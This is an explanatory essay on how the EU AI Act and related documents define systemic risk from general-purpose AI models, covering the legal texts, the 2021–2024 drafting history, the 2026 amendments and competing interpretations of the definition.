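# How EU law and policy define systemic and catastrophic risk from general-purpose AI

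## The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and the legal documents around them

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The EU adopted it in June 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, and as a regulation it applies directly in every member state. Most of the Act covers AI products and their uses. A shorter part, Chapter V, covers the large general-purpose models on which companies build many of those products. A few of its articles put extra duties on the makers of the most capable models because those models may pose "systemic risk", a term the Act defines. People who worry about engineered pandemics or humans losing control of AI more often speak of "catastrophic risk". The Act does not define that phrase, and "systemic risk" is broader, including, for example, damage to fundamental rights.

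### Systems and models

The European Commission's overview page *AI Act* lists four levels of risk for AI systems. At the highest level, the Act bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in the workplace. High-risk uses, the next level, must meet heavy requirements; examples are scoring exams, sorting CVs and assisting in robotic surgery. Chatbots and deepfakes are subject to transparency duties. All other systems are free of obligations, and the Commission cites an estimate from when it was preparing the proposal that 85% of systems would fall into this group.

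The risk level depends on how a system is used. The same text-generating software falls under the high-risk rules when an employer uses it to rank job applicants, and under very few rules when a cook asks it for recipes. But a model that can draft contracts, write code and summarise medical papers can't be classified by a single use, so Chapter V classifies such models by capability.

EU law distinguishes AI models from AI systems. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's working copy of the amended Act, reproduces the definitions. Under Article 3(1), an AI system is a machine-based system that runs with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. A model is a component of a system and needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become one. For example, a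 chatbot is a system, and the trained network that produces its answers is a model. AI agents (programs that take actions as well as answering questions) typically contain both a general-purpose model and an interface, so the European Commission applies the rules for both models and systems to them.

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose model as one that shows significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into other companies' products. Generality has no unit of measurement, so in July 2025 the European Commission issued guidelines (the Guidelines) with a rule of thumb. According to the Commission's *General FAQ* on the Guidelines, a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, the elementary arithmetic steps of a computer) and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or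 video. Models trained with less computation may also qualify, and a model above the threshold may not if it lacks generality.

The duties fall on the "provider", the company or other body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether for money or free of charge. The provider's headquarters can be anywhere. Placing on the market means making the model available in the EU for the first time, by download, through a cloud service or inside an app. The Guidelines also count some purely internal uses, where the internal process is essential to a service for outsiders or affects the rights of people in the EU. A company that adapts someone else's model rarely becomes a provider, because the Guidelines set the threshold at a modification that takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The Act does not cover models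 that exist solely for scientific research.

### Two tiers of duties

Under Article 53, all providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give usable information to the companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Under Article 54, providers from outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties and from appointing a representative, but they must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the training summary.

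The second tier is for general-purpose models with systemic risk. Their providers lose the open-source exemption and have four more obligations under Article 55. They must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it fail or misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. Under the rule reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model enters this tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the law presumes above 10^25 FLOP of training computation, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models, so the standard rises as the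 best models improve.

Article 3(2) of the Act defines "risk" as the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm. The Act contains no formula for combining them. The obvious method is to multiply them, which gives a one-in-a-thousand chance of 10,000 deaths the same weight as the certainty of ten, but a regulator could reasonably give extra weight to the very worst outcomes. The definition does exclude looking at only one of the two factors.

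Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society at large. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, which runs from the model's maker through other companies to the people who use it.

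### The supervisors

National authorities enforce most of the Act, but Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive powers to supervise and enforce Chapter V, which contains the rules on general-purpose models. The Commission must entrust this work to its AI Office. The Office is part of the Commission, not a separate agency, and under Article 3(47) references to the Office count as references to the Commission. National authorities that need something from a model's provider can ask the Commission to use its powers. Member states are represented on the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which the AI Office must consult before it evaluates a model.

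A scientific panel of independent experts supports these bodies. Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", a reasoned warning, if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level or meets the conditions for the second tier. The Commission then decides whether to act, since an alert does not itself classify a model or oblige its provider to do anything. The Commission may also appoint panel members to evaluate models on its behalf.

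### Which texts bind

The Act's articles and annexes are legally binding. Annexes XI and XII list what the documentation must contain, and Annex XIII gives the criteria the Commission uses to designate a model as having systemic risk.

Recitals are the numbered paragraphs before the first article, and they explain the legislature's reasons. They create no duties, but courts and authorities use them to interpret the articles. They are important for systemic risk because the definition in Article 3(65) names no specific catastrophe and the concrete examples are in the recitals.

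Delegated acts are binding rules by which the Commission amends or supplements certain parts of the Act. The European Parliament or the Council (the body of member-state governments) can block one by objecting within three months, a period that either can extend by another three. For general-purpose models, the Commission can use delegated acts to change the computation threshold at which the law presumes that a model belongs in the second tier, to update the criteria in Annex XIII and to revise the documentation lists. It cannot use them to change the definition of systemic risk, which only the Parliament and the Council can do, through ordinary legislation.

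The European Commission acknowledges that the Guidelines are not legally binding and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But it says it will base its enforcement on them. A provider that disagrees with the Guidelines should therefore expect to dispute them first with the Commission, its supervisor, and perhaps later in court.

The last document is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 (the Code), which providers may choose to sign. Article 56 requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate such codes. Providers are invited to take part, and civil society, academics and other experts support the process. The Code turns the Act's short, general duties into specific measures, and its Safety and Security chapter does this for systemic risk.

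### What signing the Code gives a provider

Article 55(2), as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, gives providers three ways to show compliance. Until a harmonised standard is published, a provider may rely on a code of practice, but this does not give it a "presumption of conformity", although signatories are often said to have one. A provider gets that presumption by complying with a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that a European standards body adopts at the Commission's request, and only as far as the standard covers the duty in question. A provider that relies on neither must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses.

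Under a presumption of conformity, the provider counts as compliant unless the authority can prove otherwise. A signatory to a code of practice has only a recognised way of making its case, and nothing in Article 55(2) prevents the Commission from finding that it has breached Article 55. The legislature confirmed this in Recital 41 of the 2026 amending regulation, which the website euaiact.com reprints in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*. There it described codes of practice as having "limited legal effect" and expressly denied that they grant a presumption of conformity.

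Signing is still useful because a signatory can point to measures that the European Commission already knows, whereas a provider outside the Code has to devise its own and argue that they are good enough. The Commission also undertook, for the year from 2 August 2025, to treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith, and not as having broken the Code. That year is over. A provider that does not sign still has all the duties, since these come from the Act.

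A code's weight depends on whether the European Commission has assessed it as adequate. The Commission explains, about a different code on labelling AI-generated content, that adherence does not have the same legal and supervisory value without such an assessment.

### The timetable and the 2026 amendments

The rules for general-purpose models have applied in stages, and the 2026 amendments left their dates unchanged. The amendments did postpone the rules for high-risk systems, which is why many summaries report that the EU "delayed the AI Act".

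| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | The definitions and the first bans apply |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for providers of general-purpose models |
| 27 July 2026 | The amending regulation enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce the model duties, including through fines |
| 2 August 2027 | Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 must comply |
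| 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | The postponed rules for high-risk systems apply |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), commonly called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act. Its most direct change for general-purpose models is to Article 56(6), on codes of practice. Under the earlier wording, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, the AI Office and the Board jointly assessed whether a code was adequate, and the Commission could then approve the code by an implementing act and give it "general validity" across the Union. Now the Commission makes the assessment, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion, and it can no longer approve a code by implementing act.

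That leaves a loose end. Article 55(2) still contains a reference to providers who do not adhere to an "approved" code, although Article 56 no longer has a procedure for approving one. Recital 41 points to the sensible reading, on which providers can rely on codes that the Commission has assessed as adequate. (The recital cites Article 54(2) for this. That provision is about authorised representatives, and the drafters almost certainly meant Article 55(2).)

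Other changes in the Omnibus affect model providers indirectly. Where the same company or corporate group makes both a model and a system built on it, the AI Office now has exclusive competence over the system too, with exceptions for areas such as critical infrastructure and the administration of justice. New Articles 75a to 75d set out its powers over these systems. The explainer *Digital Omnibus on AI* misleadingly describes them as powers over general-purpose model providers. They concern those companies' AI systems, while the model duties are still enforced under Articles 88 to 94 and through the fines in Article 101. The Omnibus also allows model providers, exceptionally and under strict safeguards, to process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias. It requires that the AI Office receive "adequate resources", but this is subject to the normal budget procedure and guarantees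 no particular sum.

The Omnibus did not change the core of the regime adopted in 2024, including the definitions of risk, general-purpose AI model, high-impact capabilities and systemic risk, Articles 51 to 55, and Annex XIII. Legal commentary from 2024 and 2025 on those provisions therefore still applies to the law in force, but commentary from those years on the approval of codes needs checking against the new Article 56(6).

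## How the definition of systemic risk was drafted, 2021 to 2024

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Under the EU's ordinary procedure, the Council and the European Parliament each adopt a position, and negotiators from the three institutions then work out a common text in closed meetings called trilogues. Neither the proposal nor the two positions had a category for models with systemic risk. The presidency of the Council introduced the term in the negotiations in October 2023, about seven weeks before the political deal, and gave governments a written definition eight days before the final trilogue began. The wording then changed at least twice before the Act became law.

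### The proposal and the two opening positions

The 2021 proposal regulated AI systems according to their intended use, to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. It had no rules for general-purpose AI models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. Negotiators called them "foundation models" until late 2023. *A law for foundation models*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy website, puts the omission down to timing. When the Commission prepared the law, around 2019 and 2020, foundation models were still a niche. The Commission built the law on its standard approach to product safety, which works well when the manufacturer knows what a product is for, as with a toaster, but the developer of a foundation model doesn't know what its customers will do with it.

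The proposal came closest to a rule for model developers in a recital, which said that suppliers of pre-trained models, among others, should cooperate "as appropriate" with the companies that build and use AI systems (Kutterer, 2024, *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*). Recitals are not binding, so in practice the proposal placed no obligations on these suppliers.

A different member state chairs the Council every six months, and the next three presidencies each treated general-purpose AI differently. Slovenia's explicitly excluded it, according to Kutterer. France's, in the first half of 2022, wrote a new title for general-purpose AI systems and extended some of the high-risk duties to them. The Czech presidency kept the extension but left the details to a later implementing act, so governments avoided an increasingly likely dispute. The Council adopted this version as its "general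 approach" on 6 December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It still addressed the same harms as the high-risk rules, and its duties applied to systems that might be put to a high-risk use, such as sorting job applications. It also had a large gap, since a provider could avoid the duties by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of use.

Parliament was slower, so it had time to react to ChatGPT. Its position of 14 June 2023 regulated the models themselves, before anyone builds them into a product. Under Article 28b, the developer of a foundation model had to identify and reduce reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. According to Kutterer, Parliament also wanted developers to follow general principles such as human oversight, privacy, non-discrimination and social and environmental well-being. The position set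 no capability threshold, so the developer of a modest model had the same kind of duties as the developer of the most powerful one.

When the negotiations began, the Council wanted to regulate systems that might serve a high-risk purpose, while Parliament wanted to regulate all foundation models, whatever their purpose. Neither had proposed special rules for the most capable models.

### The Spanish presidency's plan of October 2023

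Spain chaired the Council in the second half of 2023 and had to find a text that both sides could accept. Its note of 17 October to the member states' ambassadors, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the European Union, 2023), outlined a plan with three tiers. All foundation models would have basic documentation and evaluation duties. "Very capable" foundation models would have additional duties, as would general-purpose AI systems that companies or the public use "at scale".

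The presidency argued for the second tier partly on the grounds that some models have particularly high capabilities, or emergent ones that nobody fully understands yet, and deserve closer attention because of "possible systemic risk". Its two examples were a risk to life or public health at large and harm to democratic processes through massive disinformation. The term therefore covered both disasters that kill many people and damage to elections from the start, although the note did not define it. The presidency admitted that knowledge of these risks was "still evolving", so it suggested that providers work out best practices together in a voluntary code of conduct.

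The presidency defined a very capable model as one that could do more than the best existing models and that researchers might not yet fully understand. Read literally, this would have been narrower than the Act's present test, which also covers a model that only equals the best existing ones. Since nobody could measure such capabilities directly, the presidency proposed training computation as a stand-in. It gave no number, but wanted the threshold to match the best models expected in 2024 and 2025. The provider of a model above the threshold could argue that the model was not very capable, and the future AI Office could, in exceptional cases, include a model below it. Both ideas remain in the Act.

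The duties were in some respects heavier than those in the final law. Before release, outside testers vetted by the AI Office would regularly red-team a very capable model, which means trying to make it misbehave. The provider would also need a system for assessing and mitigating risks, including possible systemic ones. After release, independent auditors or researchers would check whether the provider was meeting its transparency duties. As a last resort, the Office could suspend the model.

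The presidency proposed defining the third tier by number of users. A system would be "at scale" if it had 10,000 registered business users or 45 million registered end users, though both figures were still provisional. The Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest online platforms, uses the same numbers. The tier soon disappeared, but the threshold of 10,000 business users remained, as did the idea that a wide reach in the European market makes AI riskier.

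The word "systemic" probably has a similar origin. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries, already obliged very large platforms to assess "systemic risks", and the presidency used that law as a model for other parts of the October plan. Kutterer describes the eventual deal as drawing on elements of both platform laws. But none of the presidency's notes explains the choice of word, and others outside the institutions also used it. The think-tank Bruegel separated systemic from "non-systemic" foundation models in *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence*. It considered taking into account downloads, downstream use and revenue, which measure market presence more than danger.

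### What developers and outside experts wanted

The fourth trilogue took place on 24 October, and agreement on tiers seemed close. Taylor Wessing (2023), a law firm that followed the talks, reported that Parliament had given up its plan for uniform rules covering every foundation model. In return, stricter duties would apply to the most powerful models, most of whose providers were not European.

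European developers still thought the plan concerned them. On the day of the trilogue, the European AI Forum published *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), a joint statement with three companies, including the German model developer Aleph Alpha. In a paper for policymakers the same month, Google (2023) argued that the Act should set only the objective of addressing new risks related to new capabilities of foundation models. Voluntary codes or similar forums would settle how to assess the risks and even which models to cover. Google did not get a voluntary regime, but its idea of confining the rules to new risks from new capabilities resembles the condition in the final definition that a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. The resemblance does not prove that Google influenced the definition, since the presidency had been thinking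 about capabilities too.

Experts who worried about extreme risks also wanted to single out the most capable models, but with binding rules. In its position paper on the trilogues, RCG, a group that works on global catastrophic risks, asked for a separate class of "frontier models" with particularly stringent requirements. The law would initially define this class by training computation. RCG wanted open-source frontier models to have the same duties as others, and it wanted an AI Office with its own legal personality to assess "large-scale risks". The final Act includes a computation threshold, and its open-source exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. However, the AI Office is part of the Commission, and the Act's definitions do not use the word "frontier".

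### France, Germany and Italy object

The presidency presented draft articles on 5 November and a plan for supervision two days later. The plan changed the name of the top tier from "very capable" to "high-impact" models, according to Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023). The Commission would have exclusive powers to enforce some of the duties on foundation models, and it would have to use adversarial evaluations for high-impact models.

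By the middle of the month, several governments, including those of France and Germany, opposed any stricter rules for high-impact models, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models*. France, Germany and Italy then wrote a joint paper calling for "mandatory self-regulation". They argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI systems and not in the technology itself, according to Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation*, which summarises a Reuters report. Their argument was close to the reasoning behind the Commission's original proposal. It is weaker when the harm comes with the capability, as it does for a model that can help almost anyone who has access to it design a pathogen.

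The paper still called for some rules. Agence Europe reported that the three governments wanted developers to publish technical data sheets describing their models, the results of bias studies and the intended uses. A European body would draw up guidelines, and the code of conduct would follow the principles the G7 had agreed in its Hiroshima AI Process. Companies would have some leeway on sanctions.

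Protecting European companies is the motive usually given for this position, mainly by reporters and observers. In the last days of the negotiations, Stanford CRFM (2023), a university research centre on foundation models, noted that the French developer Mistral AI had "loudly raised concerns" about the cost of compliance. Agence Europe later wrote in *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement* that France and Germany were among several countries seeking looser rules for the most powerful systems in order to protect their national champions. This account is plausible and fits the timing of the companies' complaints. But the published summaries of the joint paper give the argument about applications, and a government can sincerely hold that view while also having an interest in protecting a company.

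On 19 November the Commission circulated a possible compromise to break the deadlock. Reporters at the time described it as keeping the tiers and adding codes of practice for models "with systemic risks". If they quoted it accurately, this is when systemic risk, previously only a reason for strict rules, became the name of a class of models. Kutterer says the Commission's input helped guide the final deal but notes that its text was not public, so the published documents don't show whether the Commission or the Spanish presidency first used the phrase as a label.

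### The first definition, 28 November 2023

Nine days later the presidency sent the ambassadors draft articles in a note, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). The note contains the earliest public definition of "systemic risk at Union level". The risk had to come specifically from the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models and be capable of seriously harming "products, capital and services" and society as a whole. The presidency gave risks to national security, public policy and public health as examples. "High-impact capabilities" already had the meaning it has in the Act today.

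The November draft also defined a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", a definition that was later dropped. It covered models with high-impact capabilities whose outputs "may not be known and understood" when the developer makes and releases them, and which may therefore raise systemic risks. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, criticises the final Act for using systemic risk as a proxy for uncertainty about what these models will do, and calls the concept's incorporation into the Act hasty. The November draft supports Carey's account of where the concept came from, because its definition explicitly included that uncertainty. The final Act has no such clause in its articles, but it still relies on a provider's or regulator's judgement about poorly understood capabilities. Removing the clause therefore made the concept look firmer without making the capabilities easier to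 predict.

Under the draft's classification rule, there were three ways for a model to enter the class:

- It had high-impact capabilities, which the law would presume above 10^26 FLOP of training computation.
- It had a significant impact on the internal market because of its reach, which the law would presume at 10,000 registered business users in the EU.
- The AI Office decided that its capabilities or impact were equivalent.

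This draft introduced the link between systemic risk and the market, as a separate way for a model to qualify. A model of average ability with enough business customers would have qualified even if it could do nothing new. The presidency gave no reason for the figure of 10^26, which was also the threshold in a US executive order of 30 October 2023. The figure is consistent with the plan, from two weeks before that order, to target models that did not yet exist.

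The draft required providers in the class to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model against cyberattack and help the Commission with codes of practice. It dropped external red-teaming by vetted testers, and it required model evaluation for all general-purpose models, not only those in the class. The presidency described the proposal as containing "only very limited obligations".

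The codes of practice were a concession to the three governments. Companies would help write the detailed rules, as in self-regulation, and a provider that followed an approved code would have a presumption of conformity. But the law itself set the duties behind the codes, and the Commission could fine companies that broke them, so the three governments did not get what they wanted on the main point. On 1 December Stanford CRFM still described the Council as divided, but the ambassadors gave the presidency its mandate for the final round in meetings on 29 November and 1 December.

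### The December deal

The last trilogue took more than 37 hours between 6 and 8 December. Both names for the top tier were still in use at the time. At a briefing for journalists on 7 December, an expert used "High Impact Foundation Models" and foundation models "with systemic risk" interchangeably (Science Media Center Germany, 2023).

On the same day the presidency distributed a new compromise text, which leaked to the press and is the basis of Kutterer's analysis. Several things had changed since 28 November. The computation threshold was down to 10^25. Wide reach alone no longer put a model in the systemic-risk class, but the Commission could consider it when deciding about an individual model. Only providers of systemic-risk models, rather than all providers, now had to carry out model evaluation. Codes of practice no longer gave a presumption of conformity, which would now come only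 from a harmonised standard.

The Council presidency later explained the threshold in its note of 26 January 2024, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the European Union, 2024). It wrote that 10^25 was higher than Parliament had initially wanted and lower than the 10^26 in the Council's mandate. It did not give Parliament's figure, which Parliament must have proposed during the trilogues, because its position of June 2023 had no computation threshold. The number was thus a political compromise between the two institutions, and nobody had derived it from a measurement of where systemic risk begins. The presidency stressed that the Commission would have to adjust it as algorithms and hardware improved.

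The other change, on reach, made the class depend more on capability. It helped any company whose model was popular with businesses but well behind the best, because such a company would now face the extra duties only if the Commission decided so individually. A European developer could easily be in that position, although the presidency's notes give no reason for the change. The lower computation threshold, by contrast, could bring more models into the class. *Compromise text approved by the Member States* (2024), by the digital policy campaign group Open Future, reports that France considered the threshold too low and dropped its objection only at the end. Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, announced on 30 January that Berlin would support the agreement, and the ambassadors endorsed it unanimously on 2 February.

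### How the definition changed after November

The text that ambassadors received in January had a new definition of systemic risk. The negotiators probably settled it at the trilogue, because the presidency said January's technical work was meant to align the recitals with articles already agreed in December. The final wording, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, differs again.

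| Part of the definition | 28 November 2023 | 26 January 2024 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | High-impact capabilities | High-impact capabilities | High-impact capabilities |
| Market impact | Not in the definition | Significant, due to "its reach" | Significant, due to "their reach" or to the harm |
| Degree of harm | Potential for "serious negative impact" | "Actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" | Same as January |
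| Interests at stake | Products, capital, services and society, including national security, public policy and public health | Public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, society as a whole | Same as January |
| How market impact and harm connect | No connection | "and with" | "or due to" |
| Spread | Not mentioned | At scale across the value chain | Same as January |

Between November and January the list of interests moved closer to Parliament's, as the drafters added fundamental rights and dropped the commercial interests of products, capital and services. The definition still left out democracy, the rule of law and the environment, which Parliament had also listed in 2023, although a recital mentions democratic processes. This matches what the presidency reported about the Act in general. Article 1 mentions democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection among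 the fundamental rights it protects, but later references to risk cover only health, safety and fundamental rights, as the Council had wanted. The definition of systemic risk is broader because it also includes public security and society as a whole. "National security" was probably dropped because the Act does not apply to it.

The November definition required the harm to be potentially serious. The January definition also dropped the word "serious" and covered any actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effect on the listed interests, but it required the risk to have a significant impact on the market. In effect, the severity requirement moved from the harm to the market. "Reasonably foreseeable" is also narrower than "potential", because it excludes possible harms that no sensible developer could have anticipated. The new condition that the risk can spread at scale along the value chain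 narrowed the definition further.

In November, the phrase about reach was in the classification rule, where it described a model that "has a significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". The negotiators then moved almost the same words into the definition, where "its" grammatically referred to the risk, although a risk does not have a reach in the way a model with 10,000 business customers does. The final text uses "their reach", which refers to the models again.

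The last change was short but important. In the January text, a systemic risk had a significant market impact due to reach *and* negative effects on health, safety or one of the other interests. In the final Act, the market impact can come from reach *or* from those effects. Take a model that only a few laboratories use but that could help one of them release a dangerous virus. Under the January wording, a company could have argued that the model's reach was too small for any systemic risk to exist. Under the final wording, the foreseeable harm to public health can supply the market impact by itself. (The section on the legal definition deals with how lawyers now read these words.)

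This change was made between 26 January and the signing of the Act in June 2024, but it is unclear who made it or why. The presidency had submitted the January text subject to revision by lawyer-linguists, the officials who correct the language of EU laws and make the versions in different languages agree. Replacing "its" with "their" looks like one of those corrections. Replacing "and" with "or" widens the definition, which would normally go beyond the lawyer-linguists' role. They may have thought they were only repairing a clumsy sentence, or the negotiators may have told them that "or" was the intended word.

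### How the designation criteria changed

The criteria for the Commission's individual decisions grew from three to seven. The November draft had only the size of the model or of its training data, the cost of training, and performance on benchmarks. The version endorsed in February, which euaiact.com preserves as *Annex IXc*, lists the following:

1. the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model)
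2. the quality or size of the training data
3. the computation used in training, or estimates of its cost, duration or energy use
4. the types of input and output, with biological sequences as an example
5. benchmarks and evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
6. its reach in the internal market, presumed high at 10,000 registered business users
7. the number of registered end users

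Several of the additions concern what a model could do if misused or acting on its own. Biological sequences are relevant to engineered disease, while autonomy and access to tools are relevant to loss of control. The January text also added a recital naming such risks, based partly on work by the G7, which a later section covers. The other additions, reach and end users, are what remained of the "at scale" tier from October. The Commission can therefore designate a model for reasons that have little to do with catastrophe, and it must weigh the two kinds of criteria with no guidance in the annex on how much each counts.

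The February version also contained an outdated reference. It required the Commission to decide whether a model was equivalent to those in "points (a) and (b)" of the classification rule. In November, point (a) had covered capabilities and point (b) reach, but point (b) was now the Commission's own power to designate. Read literally, the text required the Commission to compare a model with its own decision. The final Annex XIII refers only to point (a). Recital 111 of the Act still follows the November 2023 rule, describing a significant market impact due to reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities. Article 51 no longer includes that alternative.

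## The conditions in the legal definition and how they are read

Article 3(65) defines systemic risk in a single sentence, which the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) quote in full. It contains three conditions:

1. The risk is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models".
2. It has "a significant impact on the Union market", because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to one of five interests: fundamental rights, public health, public security, safety and society as a whole.
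3. It "can be propagated at scale across the value chain".

A risk must meet all three conditions. The Code likewise lists them as the "essential characteristics" of a systemic risk, in an appendix to the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The appendix adds six "contributing characteristics", such as speed, irreversibility and the power of a few people to cause disproportionate harm. These help a provider recognise a systemic risk, but the Act requires none of them.

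The definition does not specify a number of deaths or an amount of damage. Its only terms for size are "significant", which describes the impact on the market, and "at scale", which describes the spread. The European Commission's Q&A page *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes systemic risks as "risks of large-scale harm" but gives no figure either.

The Act defines risk by both probability and severity, so a small chance of disaster and a near certainty of milder harm could both qualify. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) give an example of each in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. The first is a very capable model contributing to a biological or cyber disaster, though experts disagree about how likely and how severe this would be. The second is the subtle biases of a popular chatbot,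 which can't plausibly cause a catastrophe, but the researchers think this kind of harm is almost certainly happening already.

Because the definition sets no figure for "significant", the provider makes the first judgement about what counts. This is part of Carey's objection that the Act leaves key decisions about the content of systemic risk to private companies. A figure would be of limited help, because a provider assessing a model before release has only estimates to compare with it.

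### Three readings of "specific"

High-impact capabilities are those of the most advanced models, often called frontier models. But older models can also do many of the harmful things people fear from frontier models, though less well. Which risks count as systemic therefore depends on how exclusively a risk must be linked to frontier models. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) sets out three possible readings.

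On the category reading, a risk qualifies only if its whole category, such as help with cyberattacks, disinformation campaigns or bioterrorism, is unique to frontier models. Older models already pose all of these risks to some degree, so this reading would exclude most of what the legislature was worried about, including help with weapons. Loss of control over a highly autonomous model might still qualify, if older models can't act alone for long enough to pose that risk.

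On the level reading, a concrete risk is specific to frontier models if its combination of probability and severity is significantly higher for them than for less advanced models. For example, an old model might give a would-be attacker a textbook description of a pathogen, while a frontier model might find out why the attacker's experiment keeps failing. Both risks belong to the same category, but the frontier model gives much more "uplift", meaning it adds more to the attacker's abilities. If old and new models are about equally dangerous, the risk isn't systemic on this reading, however dangerous they are.

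The shared-capability reading is the widest. It requires frontier models to have the capability but allows older models to have it too. Under this reading, writing text and generating images would count as high-impact capabilities, and both large-scale discrimination and hallucinations (confident false statements by a model) could be systemic risks.

Hacker and colleagues would prefer a rule this wide. They think it is a conceptual error to tie systemic risk to the frontier, because a less advanced model can also do serious and widespread damage. But they conclude that the level reading prevails under the current text. They argue against the category reading because the Act's definition of risk and recital 110, under which systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities, both suggest that risk is a matter of degree. They rely on Article 51, the Code and the Guidelines to argue against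 the shared-capability reading.

Their best argument comes from Article 51, which uses the same term, "high-impact capabilities", to decide which models have the extra duties, and links it to benchmarks and training computation. If writing text were a high-impact capability, nearly every language model would have those duties, and the Act's two tiers would effectively become one.

Their argument from the Code is weaker. They note that its list of capabilities includes advanced ones, such as cyber offence, but the list also includes fairly ordinary ones, such as using tools and handling several kinds of input. The Code is also the wrong place to look for a definition, because the European Commission said in its 2024 questions and answers that the Code should not define the Act's key concepts.

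### The Guidelines and the Code's chairs

In paragraphs 34 and 35 of the Guidelines, the European Commission lets a provider whose model has passed the computation threshold argue that the model poses no systemic risk because it lacks high-impact capabilities. Systemic risks are specific to those capabilities, so a model without them can't pose such risks. The provider should supply achieved or forecast benchmark results, and the Commission strongly advises adding details such as the model's architecture and number of parameters.

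This is hard to reconcile with the shared-capability reading, because no provider of a language model could show that its model can't write text. But the two paragraphs don't settle the choice between the category and level readings, because they explain how to show that a model is behind the frontier, not which of a frontier model's many risks count. Paragraph 5 describes systemic risks as "specific to the most advanced" models, which sounds more like the category reading. However, it is weak evidence, because it is an introductory summary that also omits the condition about the value chain.

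The chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the Code's Safety and Security chapter read the definition narrowly. In a statement accompanying the final text, they called the link to the most advanced capabilities the "core component" of the definition. They had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have the extra duties. They also asked the Commission to state clearly that it would apply those duties only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities", so they evidently thought it had not yet said this.

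The chairs were worried by estimates suggesting that hundreds of models would pass the computation threshold within a few years. That is a good reason to limit the number of models covered, but the Commission could do this by raising the threshold, without narrowing the meaning of systemic risk.

Their phrase fits both the category and the level reading, but the European Commission's published chapter mostly supports the level reading. For example, it describes the risk of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks as including "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors", which is a matter of degree. However, the chapter also supports the category reading in one respect, because it lists an increase with model capabilities only as a contributing characteristic, separate from the essential condition that the risk be specific. If "specific" just meant "greater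 in more capable models", that characteristic would be redundant. The level reading can still accommodate both if the essential condition requires a marked difference at the frontier and the contributing characteristic covers any increase.

### Illegal and discriminatory content in recital 110

The recitals contain the best evidence for a wide reading. The European Commission's *Recital 110*, which reproduces the official text, includes the dissemination of "illegal, false, or discriminatory content" among systemic risks. A later passage mentions harmful bias and discrimination.

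The category reading doesn't fit these words, since models of every generation can produce such content. The shared-capability reading fits them easily. The level reading fits them with the qualification that illegal or discriminatory content is a systemic risk when frontier models make it markedly worse. This is compatible with the recital, which begins with risks that models "could pose" and then explains that these increase with capabilities and reach. Since a recital can't override an article, the level reading is the most convincing of the three, because it gives the word "specific" a real function and still gives the passage on discrimination some effect.

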